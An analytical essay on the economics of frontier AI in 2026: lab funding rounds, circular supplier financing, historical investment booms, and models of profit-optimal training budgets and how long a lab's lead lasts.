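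Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), though some accounts say more than $100 billion. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so it sold only about 5% of its equity. On 4 December its shares were 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini.

The $81 billion would pay for two years of compute at the rate Anthropic spent in the third quarter. But its spending is growing quickly, and the money is only slightly more than the company's purchase commitments and leases due in the year after September 2026. The $81 billion covers about 9% of all the company's commitments. Customers, lenders or future shareholders will have to pay for the rest.

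OpenAI began its funding round in September, hoping to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (The News International, *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface*, 2026). At the end of October, Dina reported that some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares (*OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). By early December, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit (Faisal, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, 2026).

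Investors had several reasons for caution besides OpenAI's flat revenue. The company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, more than Anthropic has lost in its history. In September it told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, almost $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier. Some investors complained that they couldn't see enough of its finances.

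OpenAI isn't about to run out of money. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances who says it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at the current rate, or until early 2028 if OpenAI's cash use doubled every year. The missing $9 billion is less than three months of current cash use, so the immediate effect on training runs should be small. The larger risk is that OpenAI can't raise the much bigger sums it would need to expand faster, including through the public share sale it plans for 2027.

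Investors seem to be choosing between labs rather than rejecting AI. They gave Anthropic, whose revenue was still growing, at least seven times as much as OpenAI had secured. One lab that can raise money may be enough to fund the largest training run. But Anthropic had first expected a valuation of $2 trillion, and the fall in AI shares that hurt OpenAI's round also affected companies that were growing well. Although labs compete for investors' money when markets are calm, a panic can cut off funding to all of them.

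### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Some of the money that labs spend on compute comes from their compute suppliers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab uses the money to buy $10 billion of chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker now owns part of the lab and reports $10 billion of sales, which it paid for with its own money. Together, the two companies have spent only the $4 billion it took to make the chips. Both do well if the lab later earns enough from customers, but if the lab fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

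This is called circular financing. *Progress and peril* (2026), the BIS's annual economic report, finds that such deals account for a sizeable share of the AI industry's financing and expected revenue. Companies disclose the terms poorly, and the BIS warns that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. It also thinks that competition encourages overspending. A company that expects only a few firms to dominate the market may rationally spend heavily to be one of them, even when the industry as a whole spends more than it can earn back. In the BIS's model of this contest, the industry's total gain shrinks as spending rises and can become a loss if AI disappoints.

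The Bank of England has similar worries. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank puts the hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure counts existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, including SpaceX's, and is not an estimate of how much the companies will lose.

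Other assessments have been milder. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate. In April, according to The New Arab, the International Monetary Fund warned that AI firms increasingly relied on circular financing, but thought that a fall in AI investment would have only a modest effect on financial stability. Compute growth may still be at serious risk, because a fall in investment that banks and pension funds can survive could stop labs from expanding.

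How circular the industry is depends on where the labs get the money they pay suppliers. Four hyperscalers have $2.5 trillion of contracted future revenue, and S&P's data business estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for 40% of it. If those two labs can't pay, the hyperscalers will lose nearly $1 trillion of the revenue that justifies current capex.

The risk is much lower for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic now earns more from customers than it spends on compute, so it can cover most of its payments to suppliers from sales. OpenAI still needs investors to cover part of its costs. Circular financing mattered more when neither lab had much revenue, and it has become less important for Anthropic. But Anthropic's ability to meet its future commitments still depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

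While investors are confident, supplier financing speeds up growth in training compute by letting labs buy chips before they have earned the money from customers. If confidence falls, a supplier may lose sales, the value of its shares in the labs and the ability to support new deals all at once. Growth in training compute could then fall much faster than customers' demand for AI.

### Railways, telecoms and AI

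Past investment booms have raised large sums. Investment in British railways peaked at roughly 7% of national income in 1847, by common estimates, and investment in US telecoms reached about 1% of GDP around 2000. AI capex is now about 3% of US GDP, well above the telecoms boom but below the railway boom. This comparison somewhat overstates AI spending, because part of that spending takes place outside the United States. AI capex is nearly 1% of world output.

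The railway figure suggests that a rich economy can spend more on one technology than it now spends on AI. But rapid growth in AI spending would soon close that gap. AI capex would go from 3% to 7% of US GDP in about a year and a half if it grew 70% a year, or in a little over a year if it doubled every year.

AI investment stands out more for its speed. In July 2026, the Bank of England called the pace of investment "unprecedented historically", according to Radio Royal. The BIS compares booms by how much investment rose from its low point before the boom, and finds that AI resembles the canal boom of the 1830s, the railway boom of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Each began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more money than it could repay, and ended in a fall in investment and a recession. The BIS chose these booms because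 they are famous and ended badly, so they don't show how often fast-growing investment ends badly. They do show that investors can lose a great deal of money on a technology even when it is as useful as its supporters expect.

S&P's data business says that one important difference from the dotcom boom is that companies have paid for AI investment from operating cash flow instead of debt. This was largely true until 2025, so the largest companies entered the boom with little debt. But in the same research, S&P's data business expects their capex to exceed their operating cash flow in the 2026 to 2028 financial years, so the difference from the dotcom boom is getting smaller. The difference also applies much less to the labs and smaller cloud companies than to Microsoft or Alphabet.

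Chips also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railways. Google expects its servers to last about six years, while railway lines can carry trains for decades. Computing equipment makes up about 60% of the hyperscalers' capex, so they will have to replace most of what they bought in 2026 by the early 2030s to keep the same number of working machines. If AI investment collapsed and stayed low, the stock of working chips would start to shrink within a few years, whereas railway tracks could stay in service after investment collapsed.

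In the short run, a collapse could even help a lab that still had cash. Cloud companies with debts to pay would cut prices to find customers, and the lab could rent a large cluster for one enormous training run. The next run would be harder because fewer companies would be building new data centres.

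## Do larger training runs pay for themselves?

Investors will keep paying for larger training runs only if they expect the new models to earn the money back. Estimates of how much spending is worthwhile differ widely. In one economic model, a lab can justify today's growth in training costs only if customers pay almost in proportion to an AI model's quality. In another, the world should already be investing about $25 trillion a year in AI.

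### How a lab would choose the size of its model

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, consider a lab with no competitors. It decides how large a model to train, how much data to use and how many tokens to sell to customers. The model's quality is

q = the smaller of a × n^α and b × d^α,

where n is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and a and b measure how efficient the algorithms are. The exponent α is about 0.3. A lab gains nothing by increasing only the parameters or only the data. With a hundred times as much compute, it can increase both tenfold, which doubles quality.

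Each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their purposes. The parameter γ describes how customers' thresholds are spread out. At γ = −1 they are spread evenly, so every equal improvement in quality brings in as many new customers as the one before. At higher values of γ, fewer customers are waiting for the next improvement. The highest price the lab can charge is proportional to

f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) ÷ γ,

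or to the natural logarithm of q when γ = 0. The table shows what happens when quality doubles from 100 to 200. Revenue rises by more than the price, because the lab also sells more tokens.

| γ | Highest price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0× | 4.0× |
| −0.5 | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| 0 | 1.15× | 1.3× |
| 1 | 1.005× | 1.01× |

The lab's profit is its revenue minus the cost of compute:

profit = ω × t × f(q) − δ × t² − (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E.

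Here t is the number of tokens sold, ω sets how much customers will pay, δ sets how quickly the price falls as the lab sells more, and E is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Training takes 6nd FLOP and serving customers takes 2nt FLOP.

Even at γ = −1, a lab that doubles quality gets four times the revenue for a hundred times the training compute. If chips and algorithms never improved, the lab would soon reach a point where training a larger model would lose money. In this economic model, training budgets keep growing only because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better.

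### How fast training budgets could grow

Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast the most profitable training budget can grow. They assume that price-performance improves 1.37× a year and algorithms 3×. At γ = 0, which they treat as a reasonable default, the limit is 3 × 1.37, or 4.11× a year. Because training compute grows 5× a year, they conclude that labs are scaling up too fast to maximise profit.

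That comparison mixes two units. The limit applies to the dollar cost of training, 6nd ÷ E, whereas the 5× is growth in FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for growth in training cost is 3.5× a year, which is within the limit. Converted to FLOP, the limit is 4.11 × 1.37 = 5.6× a year, so 5× is also within it.

The correction from 5× to 3.5× also moves the break-even value of γ, at which the limit equals actual growth, from Hao and Merrill's −0.77 to about −0.6. Customers' willingness to pay therefore doesn't have to rise as steeply with quality. Hao and Merrill also make a smaller error at γ = −1, where they give a limit of 7.59× a year. Their formula, with α = 0.3, gives 1.37^(1.3 ÷ 0.7) × 3^(1 ÷ 0.7), or about 8.6×.

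Staying within an upper limit doesn't show that spending is profitable, because the most profitable growth rate could be much lower. The limits also fit together poorly, since the formula for negative γ gives only about 1.4× a year as γ approaches zero, while the separate formula for γ = 0 gives 4.11×. Hao and Merrill expect that tighter limits are possible.

Finding the most profitable budget directly gives a better answer. Suppose γ = −1 and chips are cheap enough that the cost of serving customers is small. A lab that increases both parameters and data by 1% pays 2% more for training. Quality rises 0.3%, and revenue rises about 0.6%. Enlarging the model this way raises profit until 0.6% of revenue equals 2% of training cost, which happens when training costs 30% of revenue.

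For other negative values of γ, the best share is 0.3 times the size of γ, or 24% at γ = −0.8. Training spending then grows exactly as fast as revenue:

| γ | Best growth in training spending | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.5× a year | 7.5× a year |
| −0.9 | 4.4× | 6.0× |
| −0.8 | 3.5× | 4.8× |
| −0.6 | 2.4× | 3.3× |
| 0 | Almost none | A little over 1.37× |

Today's growth in spending therefore maximizes profit only if γ is near −0.8, and a clear acceleration would require a γ of about −0.9. At γ = 0, 3.5× growth is far too fast to maximize profit, even though it is within the published limit.

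Nobody has measured γ. If better language models explained all of the 4.3× annual growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue since the start of 2024, γ would be about −0.9. The true value is probably closer to zero, because some of that growth came from existing abilities spreading to more customers, which the model leaves out by keeping ω and δ fixed. While that spread continues, it can also pay for larger runs, because the best training budget rises in proportion to revenue, whatever causes the growth.

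Anthropic's spending is roughly in line with these shares. By the earlier estimates, its R&D compute cost between 8% and 28% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. However, that range includes experiments as well as training runs, and Anthropic also spends a good deal on serving customers, which would lower the share of revenue that is most profitable to spend on training.

A shortage of data would change the result. If a lab has already used all its data, a larger model gains nothing, so cheaper chips only reduce the cost of the same run. Spending would then fall by about 27% a year at the assumed rate of hardware progress. For 3.5× growth in spending to remain worthwhile, the supply of useful data would have to grow about 2.2× a year. Labs may be able to generate some of that data with their own models.

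Hao and Merrill conclude that if hardware stopped improving, 5× growth would be unprofitable even at γ = −1. This time the comparison is fair, because at constant chip prices compute can grow 5× only if spending does too. The corrected limit is 4.8× a year, so their conclusion narrowly holds.

The model also leaves out competition and the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Competition could raise spending if labs race for customers, or lower it if profit on each sale falls. Faster AI research would raise spending. At γ = −0.6, if algorithms improved 6× a year instead of 3×, the best growth rate for training spending would rise from 2.4× to about 4.0× a year, enough to keep compute growing faster than 5× a year.

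Hao and Merrill also rule out values of γ below −1, at which each improvement in quality would be worth more than the last. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who argued in 2025 that the value of AI rises much faster than its intelligence and saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If he is right, Hao and Merrill's assumption of diminishing returns is too pessimistic.

### Why GATE recommends $25 trillion

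*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, estimates how much the whole world should invest. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, then splits the chips between training AI and running AI workers. In the model, more training compute lets AI do more kinds of work. The planner chooses the plan that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

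With default settings, the recommended AI investment for 2025 in Epoch AI's GATE model is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output (Potlogea and Ho, *AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025). When Epoch AI launched the model, it reported a figure of nearly $20 trillion and called the result unrealistic (*GATE*, 2025). Actual AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion in 2026.

The figure is so large because the model assumes that enough compute will eventually automate all the work done by the world's workers, who earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation is ten years away and would be worth $50 trillion a year, having it one year sooner is worth about $31 trillion today at the model's 5% discount rate. Spending an extra $25 trillion would then pay off if it brought automation forward by ten months.

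Several assumptions produce this result:

- The planner receives all the benefits of automation, including those that would really go to customers or rival companies.
- In the default version, it knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring.
- Software can replace people in every task, including physical ones, without needing robots.
- Data never runs short.

GATE includes a cost for expanding too quickly. By default, this cost rises with the fourth power of investment, to represent the difficulty of building chip factories and data centres. The model doesn't include particular shortages of electricity or manufacturing capacity, and according to the paper, adding them could substantially change the results. It also measures AI progress with a single quantity, effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. In practice, the time needed to move data between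 chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. On the historical trend, the largest run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in the first half of 2027.

Potlogea and Ho tested whether the result held under more cautious assumptions. They first assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, which barely changed modeled investment in 2025. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes reduced modeled investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $15 trillion.

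This test keeps the most important assumption. The first change makes the planner undervalue research, but the planner still counts everything society gains from running AI on the chips it buys. A private lab gets only what its customers pay, so an investment that would be excellent for the world could still bankrupt the lab.

The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) raise this objection and several others in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell would divide the model's training compute by five because five leading labs duplicate one another's training runs. Fradkin thinks the larger problem is probably that companies invest too little in technologies whose benefits they can't keep. Duplication reduces what the world gets from each dollar, while the inability to keep the benefits leads labs to spend less than would be best for everyone.

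They also doubt the model's numbers. GATE's default settings imply that the world economy grows 23% in 2027, and each puts the odds of that at about one in a thousand. Changing the range of compute over which automation happens, which nobody knows how to estimate, delayed the boom by a year. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed, growth still reached 10% a year within a decade. He also suggests letting users choose how much the world saves, since governments and people of different ages won't save like a single far-sighted planner.

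Potlogea and Ho don't know why actual investment is so much lower than the model recommends. Investors may expect regulation or high taxes, or may have noticed something the model gets wrong. Potlogea and Ho still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The result is much weaker evidence about what investors will do, because investors have to be repaid from sales.

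Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, but claims only that this is "potentially justified". In Hao and Merrill's model at γ = −1, a lab spending $300 billion a year on training would need revenue of about $1 trillion, nearly eight times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

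A lab has to order compute long before it knows what its customers will pay. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described this risk to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centres have long lead times, Anthropic would have to order its compute for late 2027 almost immediately.

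Amodei said he couldn't buy $1 trillion of compute a year on that basis, because the company would go bankrupt if revenue came to $800 billion. He said the same would happen if growth were 5× a year instead of 10×, or if the revenue arrived a year late. He put the full commitment at $5 trillion because the contracts would last several years.

Amodei's other example from the interview lets us compare the possible mistakes. He imagines a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. Suppose a lab with $10 billion of revenue has to order now for two years ahead. The table shows revenue minus compute costs in that year, leaving out all other expenses:

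| Growth the lab plans for | Compute it orders | If demand grows 10× a year | If demand grows 5× | If demand grows 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | $667 billion | +$333 billion | −$417 billion | −$577 billion |
| 5× a year | $167 billion | +$83 billion | +$83 billion | −$77 billion |
| 3× a year | $60 billion | +$30 billion | +$30 billion | +$30 billion |

A lab that plans for 5× growth and gets 10× turns away $750 billion of sales but still makes a profit. If it plans for 10× and gets 5×, its losses exceed its revenue. A careful lab will therefore order less compute than its most optimistic forecast requires, so its compute will lag behind an unexpected surge in revenue.

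Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this description. Amodei said the company had bought enough compute for strong growth but not for another year of tenfold growth. Revenue then grew ninefold in ten months, and Anthropic had to buy short-term compute at high prices.

The company has since committed to spending far more on compute, an average of about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, based on the figures in its filing. Its annualised revenue was $81 billion in October 2026, so revenue would have to grow by about 44% to cover those payments, though not its other costs. The commitments are far below the $1 trillion a year that Amodei rejected, but a long stall in revenue would still leave the company paying for compute that its customers didn't need.

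Errors in forecasting demand also affect how much compute is left for training. As Amodei describes it, a lab fixes its total compute in advance, and the share that goes to customers then depends on demand. If demand is higher than expected, the lab makes more profit but has less compute for research. If demand is lower, the lab loses money but has plenty of chips for training. A surge in revenue can therefore slow training at first, while a disappointing year might lead to an unusually large run if the lab can still pay its bills.

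Patel asked why a lab that expected enormous gains from AI wouldn't use more than half its compute for research. Amodei replied that the returns diminish. In his example, raising the training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion makes the model only 1.4 times larger, and the $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. Hao and Merrill's model supports his argument. Even at γ = −1, 1.4 times as much training compute raises annual revenue by about 11%, or $16 billion on sales of $150 billion, which is less than the $20 billion cost of the extra training.

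### Can each model earn back its cost?

A lab can lose money every year even if all its models are profitable. Amodei gives the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve to customers, for an overall profit of $2 billion. But that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so its accounts show a loss of $7 billion.

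Whether this is a good business depends on the successor. If serving customers still takes a quarter of revenue, the $10 billion model needs sales of $13.3 billion to break even within a year, 3.3 times the first model's sales. That increase is smaller than the tenfold rise in training costs because the first model earned more than it needed to break even. If the second model only breaks even and training costs rise tenfold again, to $100 billion, sales must also rise tenfold, to $133 billion.

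Patel objected that the lab can't treat the next model as optional, because if it stopped training, rivals would soon overtake it and its profit might last only a couple of months. This is a strong objection to judging each model separately. If a lab must spend $10 billion to keep its customers, that money is part of the cost of serving them, at least until every lab slows down.

Amodei expects training costs to level off once models reach the largest scale the economy can support, because compute has been growing about 3× a year and he expects AI to raise economic growth to only 10% to 20% a year. He also expects just three or four leading companies, as in cloud computing, since few others could afford to enter. With so few competitors and noticeable differences between their models, prices wouldn't have to fall to the cost of serving customers. In his view, labs will become reliably profitable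 partly because their training budgets will grow more slowly.

His expectations for the next few years are very different, and he needs investors to believe them. He thought the industry's yearly additions to computing capacity could rise from 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 to around 300 gigawatts in 2029, and he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

### How long a lead lasts

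The profit on a larger model also depends on how soon somebody offers a similar one for less. In Amodei's example, the $1 billion model earns $3 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, so it pays for itself in four months. If its $10 billion successor sold four times as much, it would earn $12 billion a year after serving costs and take ten months to pay for itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller, cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often match the leading models within a year. As training runs get more expensive, such models could arrive before a lab has recovered its training costs.

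Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a lead from spending more must eventually shrink. They compare two developers who start with the same budget. One keeps its budget fixed, and the other raises spending 3.57× a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8×. They measure each model by its "loss", which is lower when the model predicts text better:

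loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is effective training compute. No model can get below 1.7, so the gap between the developers grows at first and then closes as both approach that floor. It is widest after

ln(ln 13.99 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

The fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 3.92 each year, and the bigger spender's grows by a factor of 13.99. After ten years the gap is less than half its maximum, even though the bigger spender's budget is by then more than 300,000 times larger. With an older estimate of how loss falls as compute grows, the gap takes nine or ten years to peak.

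Cheap models may catch up even sooner for customers, because most customers only want to run a model, and the price of running one at a given level of performance has fallen at least 9× a year. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best at any price, and found that their scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning had moved much closer together. Their comparison of models of a fixed size was inconclusive. Their data end in 2025, before coding agents brought in most of their revenue.

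The follow-up by Fogelson and colleagues, including all three of the earlier paper's authors, shows that the argument depends on what customers value. If the measure of performance has a maximum, cheaper models always catch up eventually. A customer who wants a program to pass a fixed set of tests can't get more than 100%, so once a cheap model reliably does that, a better one is worth nothing extra.

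The gap can last if the measure has no maximum. Suppose value rises with the logarithm of compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of A each year for the cheap developer and B for the leader. After t years, the leader is ahead by

log(Bᵗ) − log(Aᵗ) = t × (log B − log A),

which increases every year. METR's time horizon grows faster still, so a customer who wants agents to complete ever longer projects could keep paying for the largest models. Both measures can describe the same pair of models. A cheap one may come close to the leader on one-hour tasks while falling further behind in the length of task it can complete.

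The same distinction appears in Hao and Merrill's model. When γ is above zero, the price customers will pay has a ceiling, so a cheap rival can eventually offer nearly everything they value. When γ is zero or below, there is no ceiling, and a larger training run can preserve a lead. But a lab with a cheap rival can't charge the full monopoly price, because customers will pay only for the difference between its model and the rival's. Hao and Merrill's model therefore overstates what a lab with close rivals can earn from a larger run.

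Labs may also profit from a small lead if customers care mainly about having the best model. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a contract that goes entirely to the top performer, however small its lead. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn of 2026 while Anthropic's kept growing, which could be a sign that coming second has become expensive. This competition gives each lab a strong reason to pay for a larger run, but if they all do, they may end up with the same customers and higher costs.

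The fixed-budget argument also assumes that better algorithms reach everyone. If leading labs keep their discoveries secret, developers with smaller budgets improve more slowly and a lead lasts longer. Reinforcement learning and AI-generated data add further uncertainty, because a model trained with them can learn skills beyond predicting human text. Gundlach and colleagues don't claim that their result covers those skills, which may be what customers are paying for when they buy the newest coding agents.
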